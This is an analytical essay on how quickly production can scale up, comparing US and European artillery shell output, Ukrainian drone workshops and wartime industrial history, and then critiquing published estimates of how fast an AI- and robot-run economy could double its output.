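The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. General Dynamics won the contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made a shell body that met the specifications. The company had proposed adapting machines designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the slightly longer and heavier M795. Army officials knew the process was unproven but accepted it because the machines were available and adapting them seemed faster than ordering new ones (Altman 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*). The project failed even though General Dynamics had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years. The company now plans to replace the equipment and spend $200 million of its own money.

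Not all of the 46,000 bodies became finished rounds. Some may have been in transit between factories, but the plants that fill the shells had also missed their goal. The Army is adding two more filling plants, in Kansas and Arkansas, and expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. But it would have fewer bodies than that to fill. Without Mesquite, the other three plants would supply at most 71,000 a month. The Army has proposed getting 20,000 more from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers, which would bring the total to 100,000, but the new suppliers are not due until December 2028. The wartime rubber programme similarly built more capacity for making rubber than tyre factories could use.

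### Closed plants and missing chemicals

Western armies had bought few shells since the Cold War, and the United States added none to its stockpile between summer 2014 and autumn 2015. Reuters found in 2024 that one important American metal-parts plant had been using 83 machines that were more than 50 years old. In 2021 the discovery of cracks in shells halved production capacity for months.

Explosives production had declined further. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, Germany closed its last TNT plant in 1990 and Britain did so in 2008. That left one TNT plant in Europe and North America, run by Nitro-Chem at Bydgoszcz in Poland. It was still the only one in Europe in July 2025, according to Euronews (2025). The American plan to get more TNT relied partly on a factory in eastern Ukraine, which Russian troops captured in 2022.

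Nitro-Chem makes about 10,000 tons of TNT a year. A shell takes about 10 kilograms, so that is enough for a million shells if none of it goes to other uses. The American target of 100,000 shells a month would take 12,000 tons a year and Europe's target of two million shells a year would take 20,000, which together is more than three times what the plant makes. Buyers have also turned to India and Australia for TNT, but new plants take years to build. In 2026, Britain was still paying 22 companies to study sites for at least six factories for explosives and related products.

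The Army's own choices made the shortage of explosives worse. In 2014 it began replacing TNT with IMX-101, a compound less likely to explode by accident. It switched back in July 2023 because TNT was cheaper and let the same operation produce 25% more shells. The Army had also spent $147 million on a plant to treat waste from IMX-101, but never used the plant.

A new propellant plant in Virginia was ten years behind schedule in 2024. The Army depended on China and India for at least a dozen chemicals. An Army official said in May 2024 that explosives and propellants still took a long time to get into production (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). *New Army report details foreign reliance in energetics supply chain* (Minadeo, 2025) lists three such compounds that the United States still could not make enough of.

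Congress approved about $6 billion for shells and the factories that make them, so lack of money cannot explain much of the later delay. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine and reaches a similar conclusion. The Pentagon ordered Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, but it had not bought one for 18 years. Some of the parts no longer existed and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile had retired, so officials did not expect deliveries before mid-2026. Production of the more advanced PAC-3 MSE interceptor doubled between 2022 and 2024, because the Army had been ordering it before the war. This small, non-random sample suggests that orders placed before a crisis matter more than how quickly officials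 act once it begins.

European companies also wanted long-term orders before they expanded. Mykola Byelyeskov, a Ukrainian defence analyst, described a vicious circle in which producers wanted funding before they added capacity, but governments wanted to see the capacity first. Some companies went ahead anyway. Nammo, a Finnish-Norwegian producer, planned to triple output at its Finnish factory by 2026 without any orders for the extra shells.

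### What Europe's figures count

European output is harder to establish than American output because officials have variously cited what factories could make, what they did make, and what governments had ordered or promised. OSW's *ASAP* (2023) estimated the EU's maximum capacity at 230,000 shells a year. The table compares later official figures with other evidence.

| Date | Official EU figure | Other evidence |
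|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | capacity of 1 million a year | capacity of 550,000, in an internal Rheinmetall estimate for Western Europe |
| June 2024 | capacity of 1.7 million by the end of the year | current capacity of 580,000, from a Slovak industry source |
| February 2026 | production of more than 2 million a year | deliveries well below announced capacity in November 2026 |

The figures for 2024 come from RFE/RL's *EU Shell-Production Capacity, Supplies To Ukraine Fall Far Short Of Promises*, an investigation by several news organisations. The European Commission stood by its own numbers, which it based on information from governments and industry. But the lower estimates came from several separate sources and agreed closely. Eurenco, a leading European explosives maker, could supply propellant charges for at most half a million shells in 2024. Other companies make charges too, but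 Eurenco's limit is another reason to doubt that Europe could make well over a million complete rounds that year. Some producers counted only empty shells when they claimed growth.

The figure for 2026 comes from Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). If he is right, Europe has roughly doubled production every year since it began expanding. But three months earlier the European Commission (2025) had described two million a year as a capacity target, so he may have meant capacity rather than production. *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), from the trade newsletter Großwald, tracks individual plants and finds that deliveries are far behind the announced totals.

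Promises to Ukraine are similarly hard to track. In March 2023 the EU promised a million shells within a year, and by the following spring it had sent a little over half. In April 2025 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said Ukraine was receiving more than a million rounds "either in orders or in pledges", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU aims to supply Ukraine with 2 million artillery shells* (2025). Orders can take years to fill, and pledges may not yet be funded.

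Rheinmetall, the German company with the largest expansion programme, planned to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2027, then moved the date to 2030. In late November 2026 it cut the target to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). Weak demand may be part of the reason, since new orders at its weapons and ammunition business were down 6% from a year earlier. France has ordered the arms maker KNDS to raise output at one plant from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000, but only by 2029, according to Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026).

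### Drones from workshops

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers through goggles showing the view from an onboard camera. They typically cost a few hundred dollars and carry a small explosive charge. The figures below are approximate and don't all measure the same thing.

| Year | Number of drones | What the figure counts |
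|---|---|---|
| 2022 | a few thousand | rough estimates of output |
| 2023 | 300,000–800,000 | range of estimates of output |
| 2024 | about 2.2 million | official figure for output, all types |
| 2025 | about 4.5 million | FPV drones the defence ministry planned to buy |

From 2023 to 2024, Ukraine's drone output doubled about every four to eight months. Denain and Rivière (2026) report that FPV drone production has passed two million a year, but their multiplier of 1.32 covers the whole world and is much lower than Ukraine's growth. Capacity and orders differ here as well. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, while the government had contracts for about 1.5 million. Officials have counted around 500 drone makers, compared with seven before the invasion.

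Many of these makers began in small workshops, and volunteers assembled some drones at home. They bought motors, propellers, a camera, a battery and circuit boards, then fixed them to a carbon-fibre frame, soldered the connections and loaded the software. A workshop could double its output by hiring more people and buying more parts, without needing a forge or a plant for handling molten TNT.

The parts were available because other industries already used them in large numbers. According to Denain and Rivière, the world makes about seven billion cameras and 31 billion tiny motion sensors a year. Two million drones with one camera each would use about 0.03% of a year's cameras. Chinese companies also made motors and batteries for hobby and commercial drones, so Ukraine's workshops started with a supply chain that had taken decades to build.

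Drone makers could also tolerate more faults. A crashed drone wastes a few hundred dollars, and its maker can change the next batch within weeks. A faulty shell can kill the gun crew, so armies have to test each production lot before accepting it. In November 2026 Rheinmetall lowered its sales forecast and said one reason was that it expected delays in getting ammunition lots accepted.

Ukraine was at war and the countries making most of its shells were not, which could explain some of the difference in growth between shells and drones. But Ukraine tried to make shells too, and by mid-2024 it could produce a few tens of thousands of Soviet-calibre shells a month, far fewer than its drones. It was only starting to make 155 mm shells, and its minister for strategic industries expected joint ventures with foreign companies to take more than two years. By the first half of 2026, Ukrainian companies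 were receiving 80% of the state procurement agency's orders for 155 mm rounds, but the agency did not publish how many rounds that was.

### What happened when Ukraine tried to replace Chinese parts

China tightened its export rules on some drones and parts in September 2023 and again a year later. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic camera drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. China denied favouring either side. Ukrainian drone makers often had to buy through intermediaries, with delays and higher prices, but their output kept growing. The restrictions were never a complete embargo, so they don't show how many drones Ukraine could make without Chinese parts.

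Ukrainian companies have learned to make many of the parts themselves, starting with frames and antennas and moving on to circuit boards and motors. In March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. But a company that makes a part locally may still depend on foreign suppliers for what goes into it. Locally assembled batteries still need cells, locally assembled circuit boards still need chips, and locally made motors usually contain imported magnets. China makes about 90% of the world's strongest rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them.

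A country's independent output depends on the part it is least able to supply. If *s* is the number of a given part that the country can make in a year and *k* is the number each drone needs, then

*independent output* = the smallest value of *s* / *k* across all parts

Suppose a country assembles a million drones a year. It makes all the frames but only 800,000 motors, and each drone needs four, so its own motors are enough for 200,000 drones. If it makes no battery cells, its independent output is zero, apart from what it can build from stocks. It could double its total output every year by importing more parts, and its independent output would still be zero.

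Explosives are in short supply for drones as well as shells. By June 2026, waits of 12 to 24 months for explosives and propellants had become normal. That month Helsing, a German drone maker, agreed with Eurenco to develop a European warhead for its HX-2 attack drone.

Humanoid robots would have some of the advantages of drones, because cameras and batteries are plentiful. But their joints also need high-precision gearboxes called reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if they sold to nobody else. Robot production might therefore grow as quickly at first as Ukraine's drone production did, but beyond that number it could grow only as fast as the supply of reducers.

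## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ukrainian workshops doubled their drone output every four to eight months, while China took more than thirty years to put an engine of its own into its best fighter. The table compares these cases with the others. Times are measured from the decision or order, except for Willow Run and Tesla, where they are measured from groundbreaking. A dash means the measure doesn't apply or there is no useful figure.

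| Case | Starting base | First unit | Planned output | Doubling time | Supply chain | Outside help | Last to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft, 1940–44 | Small industry, large economy | – | about 2½ years | 6–9 months, later 22 | Deep, mostly at home | British and French orders | Tools, then aluminium, then skilled staff |
| Ford's Willow Run | Proven bomber, new plant | 14–18 months | about 3 years | 2 months, later 8 | Deep, mostly at home | Consolidated's drawings | Correct drawings, trained workers |
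| US synthetic rubber | Known chemistry, tiny output | 5 months | about 2½ years | 2–6 months | Several new stages | German process | Butadiene, then tyre factories |
| Manhattan Project | Laboratory traces | about 3 years | – | – | Deep, mostly at home | British research | Enriched uranium, plutonium |
| Soviet Tu-4 | Finished planes to copy | 20 months | about 4 years | 4 months, later 13 | Deep, partly missing | Interned B-29s | Reliable engines and equipment |
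| Soviet atomic bomb | Physicists, little uranium | 4 years | – | – | Deep, partly missing | Espionage | Uranium, working reactors |
| Chinese fighter engine | Foreign engines to study | – | over 30 years | – | Deep, partly missing | Licences, imports | Reliability |
| Samsung memory | Simple chip assembly | 7 months | 9 years to lead the market | – | Deep, bought abroad | Licences, foreign tools | Its own designs |
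| TSMC | State pilot plant | – | 30 years to reach the frontier | 23 months (revenue) | Deep, bought abroad | Licences, foreign tools | Newest process |
| China's chip tools since 2019 | Big chip factories, weak toolmakers | 6 years (EUV prototype) | not reached | – | Very deep, partly cut off | Former ASML staff, old parts | Optics |
| Tesla Shanghai | Proven car | 8–10 months | – | – | Deep, mostly in place | Local builders and officials | Permission to sell |
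| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Proven process | 4 years | 4½ years | – | Deep, bought in | Engineers from Taiwan | Installed tools |
| US shells since 2022 | Old, shrunken industry | – | not reached in 4 years | 21 months, then no growth | Short, with gaps | Foreign explosives | Shell bodies |
| Ukrainian drones | A few thousand drones | – | – | 4–8 months | Deep, bought in China | Chinese parts | Magnets, battery cells, explosives |

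Reaching planned output usually took at least twice as long as making the first unit. TSMC's Arizona fab is the main exception, probably because its engineers had already run the process in Taiwan for years.

The last thing to be ready was usually a material, a tool or a part rather than final assembly, and builders who solved one shortage soon met another. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) describes this pattern in American munitions production. After the fall of France, factories and machine tools were scarce. Once the tools arrived, the factories could use more metal than the mills could make, and once there was enough metal, they ran out of bearings, valves and small electric motors. During the country's first 20 months at war, more items were behind schedule than on schedule. A forecast based only on today's tightest shortage will therefore tend to overestimate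 the speed of progress.

### Which features go with speed

There are too few cases to separate the effects of each feature statistically, and the features often occur together. It is more useful to compare cases that differ in a given feature but are otherwise mostly alike.

A known design speeds up the first unit much more than it speeds up production in quantity. Samsung had a working memory chip in seven months using Micron's design. The Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, first flew about nine months sooner after Stalin's order than the B-29 did after the US Army's first request. This is weaker evidence, because the Army made that request some months before it ordered any prototypes. The Soviet Union still took about five and a half years to build 500 Tu-4s, compared with about three years for the later American combat types. Output of the 155-millimetre shell, the oldest design in the table, has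 grown more slowly than that of almost anything else there.

Production of the same kind of shell has grown at very different speeds depending on the surrounding industry. According to the War Production Board, American factories made heavy artillery ammunition, which includes 155-millimetre shells, at a rate of 3.9 million rounds a year in the first quarter of 1944 and 15.2 million in the last. Output doubled about every four and a half months. Since 2022, doubling output has taken 21 months at best, from a far smaller base. Some of the growth in 1944 was a recovery, because factories had made 6.2 million rounds in 1942 before output fell. But the Board could also decide who got new machine tools, and the country had not yet closed its explosives plants.

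Having an industry to convert helps less than one might expect if the conversion is untested, as Ford found at Willow Run and General Dynamics found at its shell plant in Mesquite. Ukraine had hardly any drone industry to convert, but its workshops could buy parts from China's very large electronics industry. Existing suppliers seem to matter more than an existing final assembler.

The ability to buy tools on the open market may matter most. Samsung and TSMC bought nearly all of theirs. China's factories still print chips on imported lithography machines, and those chips are much closer to the frontier than the lithography machines China makes itself. The Chinese government is funding both efforts, so a lack of money or political will can't explain much of the difference. But lithography machines are also unusually hard to make, which may explain part of it.

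Tight tolerances seem to cause the longest delays when the builder also has to make the tools. The contrast between the Tu-4 and China's jet engines suggests that precision slows builders down. But a memory chip needs far more precision than a turbine blade, and Samsung made one quickly because it could buy machines that were already precise enough.

Builders can build faster if they tolerate waste. They can pay for several approaches at once, as General Groves did in the Manhattan Project, or start production while most of the output is still bad, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT has done. Starting early works for chips because the maker can test each one and throw away the failures, but it doesn't work for jet engines, whose faults may take thousands of hours to appear. Tolerating waste also requires someone to keep paying, and Northvolt's investors stopped.

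### Epoch AI's reference classes

In their April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière looked for a number from past cases that forecasters could apply to robots. For six products that met a sudden rise in demand, they estimated the yearly multiplier before and after the rise. The acceleration is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one. For American fighters, it is 2.8 / 1.25, or about 2.2.

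| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
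| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Only four of the six cases fit this range, and three of those four are from the same war. Rubber is far above the range and drones are below it. Denain and Rivière do not explain in the report why they left these two out, although they give drones as an example of the acceleration.

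Rubber's low starting output is a good reason to leave it out. According to the War Production Board, output of all synthetic rubbers rose from 8,383 long tons in 1941 to 753,111 in 1944, an average multiplier of 4.5 a year. For Buna S alone, the type used for most tyres, the average over the same years is about 14.

The drone figures look wrong, or at least mislabelled. Denain and Rivière write that production of FPV drones grew from small workshops to more than two million a year. Ukraine had only about 3,000 drones of all kinds in February 2022, almost all imported whole, according to Cat Buchatskiy in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. At the row's multiplier of 1.32, growing from 3,000 a year to two million would take 23 years. Elsewhere in the report, Denain and Rivière estimate that world production of all drones, about 16 million in 2025, doubles every 33 months,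 which is a multiplier of 1.29. The row therefore probably describes the whole drone market, in which Ukraine's attack drones are a small part. Ukraine's own output grew by a factor of roughly three to seven in 2024, which would put the acceleration far above the range.

The results also depend on the years chosen. The War Production Board valued American output of tanks, trucks and other vehicles at $1.3 billion in 1941, $4.9 billion in 1942, $6.5 billion in 1943 and $5.4 billion in 1944, at constant prices. The average yearly multiplier from 1941 is 3.8 if the period ends in 1942, 2.2 if in 1943 and 1.6 if in 1944. Part of the fall in 1944 came from lower military demand, so the last figure understates how fast the factories could have increased output.

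A more basic problem is that an acceleration measured on one product may not apply to another. The multiplier before a shock mostly reflects how fast demand was growing, while the multiplier after it depends more on how fast factories could expand. Shell output was flat before 2022 because armies were buying few shells. If orders had instead been growing by 30% a year, and the factories had then expanded exactly as they did, the acceleration would have been 1.3 instead of 1.7, even though nothing about making shells would have changed.

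It seems better to use the later multipliers directly. Leaving out drones, they range from 1.7 to 4.65, which means doubling times of about 5 to 16 months. Denain and Rivière get similar figures for most types of robot by multiplying current growth by the acceleration, so the flaw in their method may not matter much to their result. But the range is so wide that after three years, output would be about five times higher at the low end and 100 times higher at the high end.

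Denain and Rivière are cautious about the range. Robots that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any product in the table, which would favour faster growth, but wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. Denain and Rivière don't know which effect is larger. They also collected less similar cases, including satellites, GLP-1 weight-loss drugs and goods that ran short during the Covid pandemic, but left them out of the main table.

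### Why one industry can outgrow its economy

All six products were small parts of their economies. American aircraft output rose even more steeply by number than by weight, from 921 warplanes in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. The rest of the economy grew far more slowly.

| United States | 1939 | 1944 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
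| Aircraft, by weight | – | – | 64-fold | 10 months |
| Industrial production (1992 = 100) | 11.9 | 26.1 | 2.2-fold | 4.4 years |
| Real GDP (2017 dollars) | $1.31 trillion | $2.52 trillion | 1.9-fold | 5.3 years |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 161 | 280 | 1.7-fold | 6.3 years |
| Steel capacity (million tons, 1939 and 1943) | 82 | 90 | 1.1-fold | 28 years |

The index of industrial production comes from Carter's *Index of industrial production-all utilities*, GDP from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*, steel from FRED's *Steel Ingot Capacity for United States*, and electricity from *Electrical Power*, a short history of that industry during the war. Steel output grew more than capacity because many mills had been partly idle. Going by figures in Time's *Paper Plans*, steelmakers had never made more than about 67 million tons in a year before 1941. In 1944 they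 made 90 million.

Output could grow faster in narrower categories of product. According to War Production Board figures, output of Navy rockets rose 194-fold between 1942 and 1944, from 330 tons to 64,039. Over the same period, total munitions output nearly doubled, and the economy grew by 12%.

Much of this growth came from moving resources out of civilian production. In 1939 prices, war output rose from $10 billion in 1941 to $54 billion in 1944, while all other output fell from $101 billion to $81 billion. That fall offset nearly half of the $44 billion increase. The government restricted production of cars, refrigerators and washing machines from February 1942, as *Iron Ore & Steel* describes, and household purchases of durable goods fell by more than 60%. The other $24 billion came from growth in the whole economy, partly because unemployment fell from 5 million to 0.8 million.

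Aircraft makers benefited more from this than most. The weight of aircraft produced rose more than eightfold between 1941 and 1943, but production of aluminium, their main material, less than tripled. Aircraft output could not have kept growing so much faster than aluminium production for long. *The Production Record* values aircraft output in 1944 at $16.7 billion, about 8% of everything the country produced. Even if Americans had made nothing else, aircraft output could not have doubled four more times unless the economy grew.

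When the United States rearmed during the Korean War, it tried to expand aircraft production without giving up much civilian output. In 1951 the government wanted to quadruple production in two years, to at least 1,800 planes a month. This meant doubling output each year, a slower pace than in the early 1940s. Yet Planes' *Obstacles Threaten Aircraft Goals* called it a far tougher problem, because the industry now had to compete with civilian firms for materials, workers and tools. Planes was the aircraft industry's newsletter, and the industry had some reason to stress the difficulty. Military production had also fallen to 66 planes a month in 1946.

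An industrial explosion of the kind Forethought describes would start with the same advantage as the wartime aircraft industry. The first robot factories could buy steel, motors and electricity from an economy many times their size, outbidding other users. As automated industry became most of the economy, it could draw less from the rest. It would then have to double its own mines, steelworks, power stations and chip factories each time it doubled its output, unless it found ways to use less of what they supply. Whichever of these grew most slowly would limit how fast the whole could grow.

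An automated economy could still grow faster than the wartime economy, which had a doubling time of five years. By 1944 more than 11 million Americans were in the armed forces and could not work in factories, a constraint that full automation would remove. The country also used most of its extra output to fight the war. Spending on new factories and equipment was about 14% of national output in 1942 and less than 5% in 1944, by the War Production Board's figures. An economy devoted to reproducing itself could invest a much larger share.

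### Failed and wasteful efforts

Most of the cases above succeeded in the end, which makes rapid growth look more dependable than it is. Suppose ten countries try to build an industry, and five succeed in three years while the other five never do. A historian who studies only the successes will report that it takes three years, but a country starting out has a 50% chance of having the industry by then.

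China's Great Leap Forward shows what such a sample can leave out. In 1958 the government set out to double steel output in a year, from a little over 5 million tons. Tens of millions of people built and ran small furnaces, often melting down pots and tools to feed them. Officials announced an output of 11 million tons, but about 3 million tons were too poor in quality to use. The campaign also took farm workers away from the harvest and contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Steel output rose to almost 19 million tons in 1960, then fell by more than half the next year. The official figures for 1957 and 1958 alone would give a multiplier of about 2.1, higher than that of Soviet tanks.

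Germany's Type XXI submarine failed for reasons more like those at Willow Run. To save time, planners had inland steel firms build it in eight sections, which shipyards then joined. Many of the firms had little shipbuilding experience, and their sections often did not fit. Germany commissioned more than 100 of the submarines, but only two set out on combat patrols before the war ended. Bombing caused some of the delay, so the programme is an imperfect measure of how fast German industry could work.

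The Axis countries also had strong reasons to hurry, but their total output of combat munitions barely grew. According to the War Production Board, it rose from $25 billion in 1942 to $29 billion in 1943, then fell to $27 billion in 1944, while American output more than doubled. Italy's surrender in 1943 and Allied bombing explain part of this, but urgency was also not enough without spare materials and workers.

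The American programme also had plenty of failures. Time's *Production Tripped Up* reported in 1942 that the government had little idea what had happened to much of the 85 million tons of steel it had given priority to over the past year. Robert Nathan, who ran planning at the War Production Board, thought that builders should tear down some half-finished factories and use the materials elsewhere. The United States could withstand such mistakes because it had nearly half of the world's steel capacity. A smaller economy that planned equally badly might have been left with mostly half-finished factories.

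## Estimates of how fast an automated industry could grow

Since 2025 several forecasters have estimated how fast industry could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Three of them put the doubling time at about a year, at least at first, compared with about five years for the American economy during the Second World War. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the three drew on one another. AI 2027 refers readers to an earlier Forethought report that it largely agrees with, and Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its main method.

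### Converting car factories

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a robot build-up that starts in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where a superintelligent AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. People build the first factories, following the AI's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to make everything themselves, but it grows faster because they can also buy from the ordinary economy.

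The one-year figure rests partly on the fact that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Weight is a rough guide because a car factory assembles parts that other factories made from metal that other firms mined, and it doesn't produce the presses and welding lines that another car factory would need. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the true figure could also be much shorter, since some plants and insects double in weeks and a superintelligent designer would have fewer constraints than evolution.

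Todd also reasons from weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If car plants could turn out half as much weight in robots as they do in cars, then

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that in under five years. The estimate depends almost entirely on the conversion, because without it, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year. Todd guesses that superintelligent help could make the build-up two to ten times faster than past ones, but asks people who know manufacturing to check the idea and warns that a single part, such as a sensor, might run short. One reader answered that surgical robots and chipmaking equipment would be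 a better comparison than cars, because people still build such machines largely by hand to very tight tolerances. The reader expected the move to mass production to take 20 years.

### From the value of factories to a doubling time

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to have three stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. About 2× would come from more productive workers, 3× from better-run firms and 2× from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers, so the number of factories no longer depends on the number of people. The estimate of about a year is for the start of this stage. In the third stage, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can.

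Forethought's main method divides the value of manufacturers' physical capital by the value they produce in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the published note has billions, evidently a slip). At that rate they would need about 2.1 years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Forethought thinks superhuman management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

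The division leaves out compounding. If new factories began producing as soon as they were finished, capital would grow at 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. The division also leaves out wear, and the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on. Including compounding shortens the estimate and including the others would lengthen it, but the note doesn't include enough information to tell which effect is larger.

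As a check, Forethought estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one to two years, because building new factories costs more than using existing ones and hurrying is expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would remove the cost of human planning and design. Forethought has less confidence in this method than in the first, and describes the whole analysis as a rough research note. At one point it even gives the initial doubling time as a few years.

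Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a steady rate. However, Forethought found no trustworthy learning-curve figures for robots and had to use figures from other industries.

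### The maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, covers the whole supply chain in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). He starts with the input-output tables, which show what each industry has to buy to make a dollar's worth of output, and adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

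A made-up economy with two industries shows how this works. One makes steel, the other makes machines, and the labour is free.

- Making $1 of machines a year takes $0.40 of steel and $1 of existing machines.
- Making $1 of steel a year takes $2.50 of existing machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $40 of steel. It therefore needs $100 of machines in the machine factories and 40 × 2.5 = $100 in the steelworks, or $200 in all. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 are extra, so

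growth rate = 80 / 200 = 0.40 a year

doubling time = ln 2 / 0.40 ≈ 1.7 years

These rates compound continuously, so 0.40 a year means multiplying by *e*^0.40, or about 1.5, each year. In the machine factories alone, $100 of machines makes $100 of machines a year. After subtracting wear, that would suggest a growth rate of 0.90 a year and a doubling time of nine months. An estimate based on the weight of a car factory has the same problem, because it also leaves out the rest of the industry.

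Delays slow growth because a machine that is waiting to be installed produces nothing. If every new machine took six months to install, the growth rate *g* would have to satisfy

2 × (*g* + 0.10) = *e*^(−0.5*g*)

which gives about 0.325 a year and a doubling time of 2.1 years.

Binder does the equivalent calculation for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017. The growth rates in the table are annual, and each row adds to the ones above it. "Round the clock" allows for maintenance and other normal stoppages, while "never stopping" does not.

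| Included in the estimate | Today's hours | Round the clock | Never stopping | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

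The main result is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. Binder expects a real robot economy to grow at a rate between the round-the-clock and never-stopping figures, before allowing for consumption.

The cost of robots and chips matters more than Binder suggests. In the essay published in August 2026, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in this cost would not affect growth significantly. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such an increase would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, lengthening the doubling time from 11 months to 18. The higher growth rate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one eight-chip server can replace more than a hundred workers.

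Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. A year is reasonable for car plants but short for chip factories. If all buildings had an average wait of two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, before accounting for costlier mining and energy.

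Metal ores would run down too slowly to make much difference, but Binder estimates that building a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. Running everything on solar power with four hours of batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45. A commenter on another posting of the essay, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would therefore probably grow more slowly than the main estimate, at least with present technology.

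How much people would consume is harder to calculate. Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that competition would keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. In the August essay, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is shorter than the 26 months in the table, so he must have changed some other assumption as well.

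### Starting from today's economy

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only when it has the right mix of industries. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now and would be about 17% at maximum growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to shift from the present mix to that one without cutting anyone's consumption.

Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. If construction delays average half a year and the economy invests half its output, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Binder estimates four to five years for the first doubling under most plausible assumptions, and 6.7 years if delays average a year and the economy invests 30% of its output. Investing more than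 about 70% of output does not help, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Reusing materials from unwanted buildings and equipment would save a few months at most.

Binder's first doubling is only moderately faster than growth in the Second World War, when American electricity production was rising fast enough to double in 6.3 years. The second doubling would be almost three times as fast as the wartime rate and has no good precedent in an economy of this size.

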